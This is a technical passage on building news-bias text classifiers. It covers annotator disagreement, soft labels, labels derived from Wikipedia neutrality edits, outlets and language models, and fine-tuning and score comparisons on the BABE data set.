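Research on offensive language found similar effects for identity and dialect. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues (2019, 2022) in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The 2019 study also found that carefully worded prompts reduced racial bias in the labels but did not eliminate it. Röttger and colleagues also cite work in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate ordinary social media comments as toxic. If a panel includes few members of a group, a classifier trained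 on the panel's merged labels is likely to learn the majority's reaction to how that group speaks.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) argues that such disagreement reflects real differences in judgement, which better guidelines cannot remove. It also criticises earlier work for sorting annotators by a single trait, such as race or party, when several usually act together. Accounting for several traits at once in news bias labelling would take far more annotators than BABE's five, who cannot represent even the main combinations of party, age and race.

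### Keeping the votes instead of merging them

A data set can keep the share of annotators who voted each way and use it as the training target, known as a soft label. A 3–2 sentence then has a target of 0.6 instead of 1. In training, the software adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy:

loss = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the target and q is the classifier's score for "biased". Suppose the classifier gives the 3–2 sentence a score of 0.95. With the merged label (p = 1), the loss is 0.05 and would rise to 0.51 if the score fell to 0.60. With the soft label (p = 0.6), the loss is 1.23 and would fall to its minimum, 0.67, at a score of 0.60. Soft labels therefore train the classifier to be unsure about sentences that divided the annotators, whereas merged labels train it to be certain.

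In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue that when capable annotators keep disagreeing, the correct label is the distribution of their votes, and the majority label distorts it. If two of five annotators called a sentence biased, a classifier trained on soft labels should score similar sentences near 0.4, so a user who wants a gate to catch them can lower its threshold. Training on majority labels pushes those scores towards 0, which makes the sentences hard to distinguish from ones that no annotator called biased.

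Röttger and colleagues also set out the case for a single label. An organisation with a content policy, or a newspaper with a style guide, wants a model that applies one standard. Disagreement between annotators then means that the guidelines are unclear or that someone has misapplied them, so the organisation should correct the guidelines or the labels before training. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and challenge it.

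They add that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. Five are far too few, because when three of five call a sentence biased, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such annotators who would call it biased runs from about 15% to 95%.

BABE does not fit either approach well. It trained annotators to apply a common standard, but alpha was still only 0.40, far below what detailed guidelines achieved for hate speech. Its annotators are also too few and too alike to represent readers in general. Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing the approaches in this way, because the labels neither follow one standard consistently nor record a meaningful range of views.

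### Experiments comparing the two

Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on three data sets. They trained a small added network on top of a fixed pretrained model and repeated each test ten times:

| Data set | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Reduction in distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 13% |
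| Politeness | 6.7 on average | 52.0% | 52.0% | 16% |
| Ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 32% |

The distance in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the soft-label loss minus its smallest possible value. The average reduction across the three tasks is about 20%. The paper's abstract gives 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone. Politeness is the task closest to news bias, since it is a judgement about wording with only a few votes per text. On that task, soft labels made the scores reflect disagreement better without changing accuracy.

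When each item has few votes, training on one vote at a time may work better than training on a soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers this way in *Same Target, Different Basins*. A bias classifier would see a 3–2 item labelled "biased" in three passes through the data and "neutral" in two. On average this gives the same training target as the soft label, but it adds random variation where annotators disagree.

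Measured against the votes of the full group of annotators, the loss was 0.51 after training on all the votes and 0.73 after training on majority labels. With only five votes per image, soft labels gave 0.59 and single votes about 0.56. The gain from using single votes instead of soft labels was small, and the image models made 200 passes through the data. The BABE models stopped improving after three or four passes, too few to use all five votes at one vote per pass.

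In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) clustered annotators who tended to agree, usually into three groups. They then trained a model to predict each group's label and took the majority of the predictions. Across about 40 data sets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, ordinary majority labels gave the best result on only three. For hate speech, average macro F1 was 0.61 with majority labels and 0.74 with the best clustering method.

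But some of those majority-label results look like failed training runs. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of the tweets are neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would have a macro F1 of 0.265, exactly the score reported for majority labels. The reported Yorùbá score of 0.219 also matches the score of a model that always gives the most common answer, and another table in the same paper lists the Yorùbá score as 0.519. The average advantage of clustering is therefore probably overstated.

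Soft labels can also lower the usual scores. When *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* compared BERT models, those trained on soft labels matched the vote shares better but could have a lower F1. This is partly because F1 depends only on whether a score falls on the right side of the threshold, so a model gains nothing for giving 0.6 instead of 0.95 to a sentence that annotators disagreed on. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, avoids this by scoring systems on how well they predict the spread of votes and, in a separate task, individual annotators' answers.

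None of these comparisons used news bias labels, so it is unclear which method would work best for a bias classifier. The labels from all eight annotators for BABE's 1,700 shared sentences are public, which is enough for a first test. A researcher could train one model on the majority label of four annotators and another on their vote shares, then check which better predicts the other four annotators' votes on sentences that neither model has seen.

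## Labels from Wikipedia edits, news outlets and language models

At BABE's rate of nearly €1.90 a sentence, 50,000 labelled sentences would cost about €94,000. Researchers who need that many can infer labels from existing data, such as Wikipedia edits or the names of news outlets, or have language models do the labelling. All of these methods produce some wrong labels. Random errors do limited harm because they largely cancel out over enough sentences, but systematic errors are worse because the classifier learns them, and more data of the same kind does not help.

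### Sentences before and after a Wikipedia edit

Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, and editors often leave a comment explaining why they changed an article. Pryzant and colleagues collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 whose comments gave neutrality as the reason. They treated the sentence before the edit as biased and the sentence after it as neutral. To keep only changes of wording, they dropped revisions that:

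- changed more than one sentence
- changed fewer than four characters or more than half the words
- involved mostly proper nouns
- corrected spelling or grammar
- added references or links
- altered tables, punctuation or similar elements

They then matched each old sentence with the most similar new one and discarded the pairs that differed most in length. The result, the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, has 181,496 pairs, of which 55,503 differ by a single word. As further neutral examples, it includes 385,639 sentences that editors left unchanged next to one they edited.

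The two sentences in a pair share a topic and most of their words, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by subject. The unedited neighbouring sentences match the biased ones less closely and are shorter, averaging 22.6 tokens against 28.2, so a classifier trained on those two groups could get some answers right from length alone. It is also unclear whether the editor read the neighbouring sentences.

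After filtering, the corpus contains mostly bias that an editor could fix by changing part of a sentence. A deleted sentence has no neutral version, so it cannot form a pair. Hube and Fetahu gathered 280,538 statements from neutrality edits that changed only one statement, and in 46% of cases the editor had deleted it. Some editors' comments objected to a statement's relevance or to how often an article repeated a point, problems that rewording would not fix. The limit on changed words also removes sentences that needed heavy rewriting.

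### What the "biased" and "neutral" labels mean

Several groups have checked by hand how many of the "before" sentences are biased. In *WIKIBIAS*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) repeated the extraction on a later copy of Wikipedia and did the largest check of sentence pairs.

| Check | What people judged | Share biased |
|---|---|---|
| Pryzant and colleagues | 500 pairs | 94% |
| Zhong and colleagues, first sample | 499 pairs | 87% |
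| Zhong and colleagues, full annotation | 4,099 pairs | 83% |
| Hube and Fetahu | 4,952 single statements, some of them deleted by editors | 37% |

The last figure is much lower partly because it includes deleted statements, whose wording may have been fine. The crowd workers also saw each statement alone and had to say whether they could think of a more neutral wording, while Zhong and colleagues' annotators saw both versions with the changes marked. People can notice much more easily that "in order to" presupposes success when they see the replacement, "which could help", next to it. A classifier, like the crowd workers, is given one sentence at a time, so some correct labels in the corpus may depend on a comparison it cannot make.

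People may disagree about whether an edit concerns point of view, even when they can see the edit. In *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia* (2021), at least three people judged each of 434 edits and disagreed strongly on this question.

The "neutral" labels have had less checking. In *WIKIBIAS*, annotators judged only whether the edit had removed bias, and every "after" sentence was automatically labelled "neutral". In practice, the label means that an editor left the sentence that way. For example, one editor changed "Go is the deepest game in the world" to "Go is one of the deepest games in the world". The new version is more modest but still an opinion, and it is labelled "neutral".

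Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that, under Wikipedia's policy, articles are supposed to become neutral through the combined effect of many edits, and an individual edit need not be neutral. They consider classifiers trained on edits a good fit for judging tone within Wikipedia. They advise against using these classifiers to compare Wikipedia with other sources without first testing them on those sources, because Wikipedia's encyclopedic style is so distinctive.

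In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers compare editors' versions with rewrites by GPT-4. The workers rated GPT-4's version more neutral 70% of the time, which suggests that many of the editors' versions could have been more neutral. It does not mean that 70% of them were still biased, because GPT-4 had also improved grammar and style, which may have swayed the workers.

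The same researchers gave GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium a balanced set of 300 sentences from the corpus and asked which were biased. The best prompt reached 64% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Across the main prompts, the models matched the label for 63% of the "before" sentences and 53% of the "after" ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models could not apply Wikipedia's norms as its editors do. That is probably part of the explanation, and these models are now old. The labels may also be at fault, because the task treats each sentence as either biased or neutral when "before" and "after" only show which of two sentences is more neutral.

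The "after" labels are the greater worry when a classifier is used as a gate. Thousands of the sentences labelled neutral still contain some bias, and a classifier trained on them learns to pass similar ones.

### Headlines labelled by outlet

Distant supervision means training a model on labels inferred from a proxy, such as a sentence's source. Spinde and colleagues used it to collect extra training data for their BABE classifiers. They searched for headlines on contentious American issues and used a published chart of media bias to label the 45,605 from partisan outlets as biased and the 83,143 from outlets with high journalistic standards as neutral.

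The method relies only on biased words being more common in some outlets than in others. That is likely true, but many individual labels will still be wrong. Suppose 20% of the partisan headlines and 5% of the others contain loaded wording. Four in five of the "biased" labels would then be wrong, as would almost a third of all the labels. Spinde and colleagues consider the headlines too noisy for testing, so they used them only for an extra round of training before fine-tuning on human labels. The extra training slightly raised BERT's F1.

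The larger problem is that the model may learn to recognise the outlet rather than loaded wording, because training favours whatever predicts the label best. In the example, loaded words appear in only a fifth of the partisan headlines, whereas an outlet's punctuation habits, usual subjects or way of naming politicians could appear in most of them. *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises* (2017) found such markers in Russian news, where several outlets, including Kommersant and Izvestia, used words that identified them.

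Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, measured how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on having seen the same outlets in training. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with each article individually rated as left, centre or right, and removed author and outlet names. They then trained BERT twice and tested it both times on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. Accuracy was 80% when the training data included other articles from those 12 outlets, but 37% when it did not. Always choosing the most common label would have given 42%.

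BERT could also identify which of the 73 outlets an article came from, with 80% accuracy. People had rated each article individually, so better labels would not have solved the problem. Only 3% of the articles had a rating that differed from their outlet's, so a model could predict the ratings nearly as well by recognising the outlet as by recognising the slant.

Baly and colleagues tried two remedies:

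- **Adversarial training** adds a second classifier that tries to guess the outlet from the encoder's numbers. The encoder's training penalises it when the guess succeeds, which pushes it to drop information about the outlet. Accuracy on new outlets rose to 46%.
- **Triplet training** uses sets of three articles on one topic. It moves an article's numbers closer to those of an article with the same slant from a different outlet, and away from those of an article with a different slant from the same outlet. Accuracy rose to 51%.

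Both remedies helped, but even with the better one, the model misclassified almost half the articles. A model that used only the Twitter biographies of the outlet's followers reached 63% accuracy.

These experiments concerned the political lean of whole articles. A single headline reveals less about its outlet, so the effect on Spinde and colleagues' data may be smaller. But Baly and colleagues also describe a 2019 competition to detect extremely partisan articles, in which the organisers labelled 754,000 articles by outlet and 1,273 by hand. All the top systems did best when their developers ignored the articles labelled by outlet.

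### How language models labelled Anno-lexical

Horych and colleagues used language models to build Anno-lexical, a data set of news sentences labelled for lexical bias. They worked in five steps:

1. They collected articles from outlets that two rating services, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, had both placed on a scale from left to right. They kept the articles on which the two services agreed.
2. They split the articles into sentences and removed unusable text, which left about 400,000 sentences.
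3. They ran an existing bias classifier over the sentences. From each of five parts of the political spectrum, they drew the same number of sentences, half of them flagged by the classifier and half not. This gave 64,712.
4. Three language models, Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B, labelled each of these sentences, and the majority decided.
5. Within each part of the spectrum, they dropped sentences from the larger class until half were biased and half neutral. The final data set has 48,330 sentences.

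Each prompt included eight labelled examples, each with a short explanation by GPT-4 of why the label was right. From a pool of 100 BABE sentences, a program chose the eight most similar to the sentence being labelled. Horych and colleagues had also picked the three models partly for their scores on BABE, so the labels, though cheap, still depend on BABE's annotators.

The researchers then trained a RoBERTa classifier on the new labels and another on BABE's human labels, and tested both on 1,000 BABE sentences that neither had seen:

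| | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, the best of the three annotators | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.614 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.639 |
| Classifier trained on 34,000 model labels | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.662 |
| Classifier trained on 3,000 human labels | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.678 |
| Classifier trained on 3,000 model labels | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.638 |

The two main classifiers scored 0.662 and 0.678, too close to say with confidence which is better. With 1,000 test sentences, chance could move either score by about 0.05, and the researchers trained each classifier only once. The classifier trained on the smaller sample of model labels did worse, which suggests it took many more model labels to match 3,000 human ones.

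The classifier trained on 34,000 model labels missed 19% of the biased sentences, compared with 23% for the one trained on human labels, but it wrongly flagged more neutral sentences as biased. That might be a worthwhile tradeoff for a classifier that selects sentences for debiasing, although this one was also more sensitive to irrelevant changes to a sentence.

The classifier also did better than the majority vote of the three models that supplied its training labels. This can happen when some label errors are random, because training on many sentences averages them out. Errors common to all three models would remain, and there seem to have been many. Each model labelled about 80% of the test sentences correctly. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 89% of the time, for an MCC of roughly 0.78. Its actual MCC was 0.639, which corresponds to about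 82% accuracy, so the models mostly went wrong on the same sentences.

### How blind spots pass into the new data

Pre-sorting with a bias classifier reduces the share of biased sentences that the classifier misses, as the earlier example with 100,000 sentences showed. The language models can correct the labels of the few that are still sampled, but they can't recover the rest. If they also miss the bias in a sentence, they label it neutral, which trains the new classifier to make the same mistake.

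The older classifier had sorted 32,356 sentences into each class, but only 24,165 in each remained after the final balancing. Unless many sentences dropped out for other reasons, the models must have labelled at least 8,191 of the 64,712 sentences, or about one in eight, differently from the older classifier.

Balancing the classes then removed some of those corrections. If the models labelled more sentences neutral than biased in every part of the spectrum, there would have been 40,547 neutral sentences, and balancing would have removed 40% of them, including about 3,300 that the older classifier had flagged as biased. Such sentences are especially useful for training because they resemble biased ones so closely that a classifier can mislabel them. If the biased class was larger, balancing would instead have removed biased sentences that the older classifier had missed, which are the most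 important ones for training a gate. Someone repeating the work could keep all the sentences and give the smaller class more weight in training.

Testing on BABE would reveal little of this, because its labels reflect the same standard that guided the language models. If BABE's annotators labelled a subtly biased sentence neutral, a classifier that also labels it neutral is counted as correct.

### Labels from newer models

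No 2026 study appears to have repeated this comparison with current models, so it isn't known whether their labels would now train a better bias classifier than human ones. The original experiment suggests they might. GPT-4 Turbo, which Horych and colleagues left out because of its cost, reached an MCC of 0.683 on BABE's training sentences without any examples and 0.753 with the prompt used for Anno-lexical. The three chosen models scored between 0.61 and 0.63 with that prompt.

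GPT-4 Turbo would match BABE's labels better than the classifier trained on them if it did as well on the test sentences. Some of its advantage may come from the explanations in the prompt, which GPT-4 had written. BABE may also be in the training data of newer models, because it has been public since 2021. Horych and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 for this and found no sign of it, but each new model would need its own check.

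Researchers have also used language models to label data for related tasks. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of posts written to provoke anger on Japanese X, used a language model to label the training data, had people check a sample, and trained encoders on the labels. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) applied Gemma 4 to 8,358 Albanian news articles and described the resulting labels as a "fast bootstrapping layer" that does not replace human checking. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), three language models labelled 3,575 BABE sentences for whether they expressed fact or opinion.

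Newer models can still share errors. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a Llama model with Gemma 4 on sorting documents by type of event. Both often confused "assassination" with "other", while only one confused "riot" with "other". A vote among several models can correct an error that only one of them makes, but not an error they share. The two models followed the same written instructions, which may have caused the shared confusion, so adding a third model with those instructions might not help.

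The direction of the errors also matters. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences biased when given no examples, while Mistral-Medium leaned towards "neutral". *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared labels from language models and people on 500 Bengali social media posts. The models used "neutral" 27% more often than people did and "hateful" only a fifth as often. A similar tendency in news labelling would put biased sentences in the neutral class, and a classifier trained on those labels would miss more bias. A builder could check for this by having people label a random sample of the sentences the models labelled neutral, without seeing the models' labels.

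## Fine-tuning the classifier

Fine-tuning requires a pretrained encoder, a file of labelled sentences and a single graphics card. Krieger, Spinde and colleagues (2022) report in *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News* that each run on BABE took about 15 minutes. The procedure below follows the settings published for BABE and uses common practice for any that were not published.

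### Splitting the data

The builder first divides the sentences into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The builder uses the validation set to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold, and uses the test set only once, at the end. The public version of *BABE* on Hugging Face has a fixed split of 3,121 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences.

Spinde and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation rather than a single test set, because one test set drawn from 3,700 sentences gives unstable scores. They divided the sentences into five equal parts, each with the same share of biased sentences. They trained the model on four parts (2,960 sentences) and tested it on the fifth (740 sentences), repeating this five times with a different part for testing each time. They then averaged the five scores.

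Near-duplicates must stay on one side of the split between training and test data, or the model can score well by memorizing them. Newspapers reprint agency reports, and the two sentences in a Wikipedia pair may differ by one word. Sentences from one article also share names and style, and the experiment by Baly and colleagues showed how much a model can gain from seeing the same outlet in training. The BABE download lists the article link for each sentence, so a builder can assign whole articles to one side and search for remaining pairs that share most of their words. Spinde and colleagues balanced their folds by label but do not mention grouping by article, so their scores may be slightly too high.

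### The added layer and the loss

The added layer in Krieger and colleagues' models has 1,538 weights, which start at random values, while the encoder has more than 100 million pretrained ones. Training adjusts both sets. On each training pass, dropout sets a random 20% of the marker's 768 numbers to zero, which makes the layer less likely to depend on just a few of them.

Training reduces the binary cross-entropy introduced earlier, averaged over N sentences:

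L = −(1/N) Σ [y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

The merged label y is 1 for "biased" and 0 for "neutral", and q is again the model's score. For a sentence with a score of 0.82, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, if the label is "biased" and −ln 0.18, or 1.71, if it is "neutral".

The correction to the added layer is proportional to q − y, which is −0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. A confident mistake therefore changes the weights much more than a correct answer does. The change is just as large when the model is right and the label is wrong.

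### The training loop

With BABE's settings, training runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 64 training sentences at random and compute their average loss.
2. Calculate how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly.
3. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and a method called Adam adapts it for each weight.
4. Continue until the model has seen every training sentence once. This is one epoch, or 47 batches.
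5. Measure the loss on the validation set after each epoch. Stop after two epochs without improvement and restore the weights from the best one.

BABE's models stopped improving after three or four epochs (fewer than 200 steps). Without early stopping, a model this large can memorise its few thousand training sentences. Spinde and colleagues do not say which sentences they used to decide when to stop. If they used the test fold, their scores are a little too high.

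The paper gives the learning rate as "5^-5", which equals 0.00032. The intended value is almost certainly 5 × 10^-5, or 0.00005. Krieger and colleagues used 0.00001 and Ghosh and colleagues used 0.00002, so the literal value would be 16 to 32 times higher. A rate that high could destroy much of what the encoder learned in pretraining.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose missing a biased sentence is k times as bad as flagging a neutral one. For a sentence with score q, the expected loss is kq if it is passed and 1 − q if it is flagged. Flagging has the lower expected loss when q is above 1/(1 + k), so if a miss is four times as bad, the threshold should be 0.2.

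This rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, but fine-tuned models are often overconfident. It is safer to find the threshold that catches, say, 90% of the biased validation sentences, and then check how many neutral ones it flags. Choosing the threshold on the test set would inflate the test results.

### What each choice gained on BABE

Spinde and colleagues compared these models by five-fold cross-validation:

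| Model | Macro F1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made word features | 0.569 | 0.008 |
| DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | 0.777 | 0.009 |
| BERT | 0.789 | 0.011 |
| RoBERTa | 0.799 | 0.011 |
| RoBERTa, trained first on headlines | 0.799 | 0.017 |
| BERT, trained first on headlines | 0.804 | 0.014 |

BERT scored 0.220 higher than the classifier using word features, a difference far too large to be chance. The other differences are much less certain. Training BERT first on headlines labelled by outlet added 0.015, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.018 if the two scores are independent. The same headlines did not improve RoBERTa's score. A fold-by-fold comparison would be more precise, but the paper gives only averages.

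Increasing the number of human-labelled sentences from 1,700 to 3,700 raised BERT's score from 0.762 to 0.789 and RoBERTa's from 0.775 to 0.799. The gains may not be due only to the extra labels, because the larger set also has different test sentences and five annotators per sentence instead of eight.

### Training on Wikipedia first

Krieger and colleagues added an intermediate step called domain-adaptive pre-training. They trained each model for one epoch to distinguish the "before" and "after" sentences of the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, then fine-tuned it on BABE. The Wikipedia corpus has far more examples of biased wording than BABE, though in a different style.

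All four models improved. BERT's score rose from 0.789 to 0.809, RoBERTa's rose from 0.799 to 0.814, and the scores of BART and T5, two models designed to generate text, rose by about 0.01 each. The adapted RoBERTa is called DA-RoBERTa.

They checked the gains with McNemar's test, which uses only the sentences that one model labels correctly and the other does not. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of these sentences each model labels correctly, and it must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. With 100 such sentences, a 60–40 split gives 4.0, which is significant. RoBERTa's gain was barely significant (p = 0.049), and BART's just missed significance (p = 0.057).

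A later test did not reproduce the gain. In *MAGPIE*, Horych, Wessel and colleagues (2024) ran each model 30 times with different random starting points and got an average F1 of 0.778 for DA-RoBERTa and 0.808 for plain RoBERTa. One possible reason is that the published DA-RoBERTa was built on a multilingual version of RoBERTa, which may have put it at a disadvantage in English. Ghosh and colleagues describe it that way, but Krieger and colleagues describe it as built on the ordinary version. Wikipedia training may still help, but the evidence is weak.

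### Training on many related tasks

MAGPIE extends the intermediate step to 59 tasks, with about 1.2 million labelled sentences on subjects such as sentiment, emotion, hate speech, fake news and gender bias. The tasks share one encoder, but each has its own added layer. Every training step includes the same number of sentences from each task, so the largest data sets do not dominate. When two tasks would push the encoder's weights in opposite directions, the software removes the conflicting part of the change. The encoder then goes through ordinary fine-tuning on BABE.

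| First stage of training | F1 on BABE, average of 30 runs |
|---|---|
| None (plain RoBERTa) | 0.808 |
| Ten random tasks | 0.819 |
| Ten tasks chosen for similarity to BABE | 0.823 |
| All 59 tasks | 0.841 |

The gain of about 0.033 is too large to come from lucky starting points, since the runs varied by only about 0.01. But all 30 runs used the same test set of roughly 600 sentences (15% of BABE), so they do not show how the result would change with different test sentences.

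It's also unclear why the method works. When the researchers trained the model on pairs of task groups, most groups slightly worsened each other's results. Choosing similar tasks barely beat choosing at random, so the number and variety of tasks seem to matter more than how closely they resemble bias detection. The practical benefit is clearer, since the multi-task encoder needed only about 15% as many fine-tuning steps on BABE.

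### The bias-detector model

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa on BABE without the intermediate step, using batches of 32. They report a macro F1 of 0.926 for this bias-detector, against 0.836 for DA-RoBERTa. The difference was significant by McNemar's test in all five folds, with an average statistic of 43.

They also ran a 5×2 cross-validation t-test. This test splits the data in half five times, trains both models on each half and tests them on the other, and compares the difference in their scores with how much that difference varies. The result was t = 29.8, which is extremely high. They might have scored finished models on each split instead of retraining them, which would help explain the result because the difference would then hardly vary.

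Neither test can detect the possible overlap between training and test sentences mentioned earlier, and an overlap makes a gap in scores look more significant. A later evaluation suggests that the sentences did overlap. Ghosh and Werner (2026), in *LLM BiasScope*, tested bias-detector on BABE's fixed 1,000 test sentences and found a precision of 0.924 and a recall of 0.801, which works out to a macro F1 of 0.852. If the model had learned from the other 3,121 sentences and scored about 0.95 on them, its average over the whole data set would be 0.926, the same as the original figure. The 0.852 is therefore probably the right score to use.

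### Which scores are comparable

Several groups have fine-tuned plain RoBERTa on BABE, so any differences between their scores come from the data, the split and the settings. Hugging Face also hosts a developer's reproduction. The macro F1 below for Horych and colleagues' classifier and bias-detector is calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Plain RoBERTa fine-tuned by | Test sentences | Macro F1 |
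|---|---|---|
| Spinde and colleagues | Five folds of the original 3,700 | 0.799 |
| MAGPIE's developers | 15% held out, 30 runs | 0.808 |
| Horych and colleagues | Fixed 1,000 | 0.833 |
| Ghosh and colleagues (bias-detector) | Fixed 1,000 | 0.852 |
| Developer on Hugging Face | Five folds of the public version | 0.857 |

The range is almost 0.06, wider than the gain from any of the extra training methods. MAGPIE's 0.841 is a real improvement over the 0.808 from the same experiment, but the reproduction's higher score of 0.857 does not show that MAGPIE is worse. The reproduction's best fold reached 0.876, so the average is the better figure to quote.

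Part of the range may come from changes to BABE. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the public version's 4,121 sentences to further rounds of annotation. This version has 421 more sentences than the original but about 476 more biased ones, so its makers must have relabelled or replaced some of the original sentences.

Papers also report different kinds of F1 score, which are easy to confuse. Spinde and colleagues call their score a weighted F1 in the text and a macro F1 in the table, though the two differ little when the classes are nearly equal in size. Joshi and colleagues checked MAGPIE's code and confirmed that its 0.841 is a macro F1. Ghosh and Werner report F1 for the biased class only (0.858 for bias-detector).

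*HierBias* used yet another split, with about 370 test sentences. Its lead of 0.022 over bias-detector is about eight sentences. The model is designed to use the rest of the article as context, but BABE consists of separate sentences, so it is unclear what context the model had.

### Encoders and prompted language models

The fixed test set also allows a direct comparison with large language models that are given only instructions. Joshi and colleagues tested Qwen-3.5 (122 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They also built a system in which three copies of Llama look for loaded words, evidence and framing, then debate unclear cases.

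| System | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 | Missed, of 559 biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bias-detector (fine-tuned RoBERTa) | 0.924 | 0.801 | 0.852 | 111 |
| Horych and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.916 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 127 |
| DA-RoBERTa | 0.970 | 0.705 | 0.823 | 165 |
| Three Llama 3.3 copies with debate | 0.880 | 0.816 | 0.834 | 103 |
| Qwen-3.5, one prompt | 0.935 | 0.699 | 0.805 | 168 |
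| Llama 3.3, one prompt | 0.910 | 0.508 | 0.692 | 275 |

With a single prompt, both language models were usually right when they flagged a sentence but missed many biased ones. The debate system raised recall to the best encoder's level but lowered precision somewhat. An agent's vote for "biased" counts only if it quotes a phrase from the text, while a vote for "neutral" keeps some weight without evidence. A final check can change "biased" to "neutral" but never the reverse. These rules suit a tool that should avoid false accusations, but one that must not miss bias would need the opposite rules.

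Joshi and colleagues report that their debate system beats fine-tuned RoBERTa by 2.5 points of F1. However, the precision, recall and accuracy they give for RoBERTa cannot all be correct for a test set with 559 biased sentences. The three figures fit a test set where about half the sentences are biased, so they may come from other data. Bias-detector, tested on the right sentences, scored slightly higher than the debate system.

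The debate system takes 16.5 seconds and costs $0.0065 per sentence, or about $6,500 for a million sentences. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned encoders matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four general classification tasks, and were much faster and cheaper. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models often matched or beat encoders, but that encoders beat most of them when the labels followed specific guidelines. Bias labels also follow specific guidelines, because they depend on what the annotators learned to count as bias.

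### GPT-4 Turbo's higher score

Horych and colleagues report the highest MCC for a language model on BABE. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.68 to 0.83, depending on the prompt, and their fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.678. These scores are not directly comparable, because they tested GPT-4 Turbo on BABE's training set, when choosing which models to use as annotators, and RoBERTa on the test set.

The sentences in the two parts may not have been equally hard. Of the three smaller language models run on both parts with the same kind of prompt, one scored the same on each and the other two scored 0.03 and 0.06 lower on the test part.

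GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.83 with a prompt that included two labelled BABE examples and GPT-4's explanations of them. The score fell to 0.786 with four such examples and 0.753 with eight. Without any labelled examples, it was 0.683 to 0.697, about the same as RoBERTa's. The 0.83 comes from a single run with the best of several prompts, so it probably overstates how well the model would do on new sentences. Some of the 100 BABE sentences in the pool of examples may also have been among those scored, in which case the prompt would have contained the correct label for them.

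GPT-4 Turbo may still be better than the encoder, but a fair comparison would require fixing the prompt in advance and using the 1,000 test sentences. There appear to be no published BABE scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Since Qwen-3.5 with one prompt is within 0.05 of the best encoder, a stronger model could well overtake that encoder.

### Fine-tuning a large language model

Developers can also fine-tune large language models, though researchers have tested this less. In *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers*, Menzner and Leidner (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 50 sentences from MBIC, the data set labelled by crowd workers. Precision rose from 0.718 to 0.865, but recall fell from 0.926 to 0.537. A second version, fine-tuned on 50 blocks of ten sentences, had a precision of 0.816 and a recall of 0.788.

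The best F1 in the study was 0.823, for GPT-4 without fine-tuning. This is only slightly above the 0.79 that flagging every sentence would have given, since 66% of the sentences were biased. GPT-4 flagged 1,418 of the 1,551 sentences, including 415 of the 533 neutral ones. When it received the same sentences in blocks of ten, its recall fell from 0.985 to 0.726, so how a user groups the text can matter as much as the choice of model. These models are now old, and 50 examples is a very small training set, so the results are weak evidence of what fine-tuning a current model could achieve.

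### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Even a perfect classifier would not match every label in a test set, because some labels depend on which annotators voted. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) describes a simple model of this noise, in which each sentence has a true label and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e).

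BABE's annotators disagree on about 30% of pairs, so the chance e that one annotator mislabels a sentence is about 0.18. A majority vote of five is wrong when at least three annotators are wrong, which happens for about 5% of sentences. A perfect classifier would therefore agree with about 95% of the labels.

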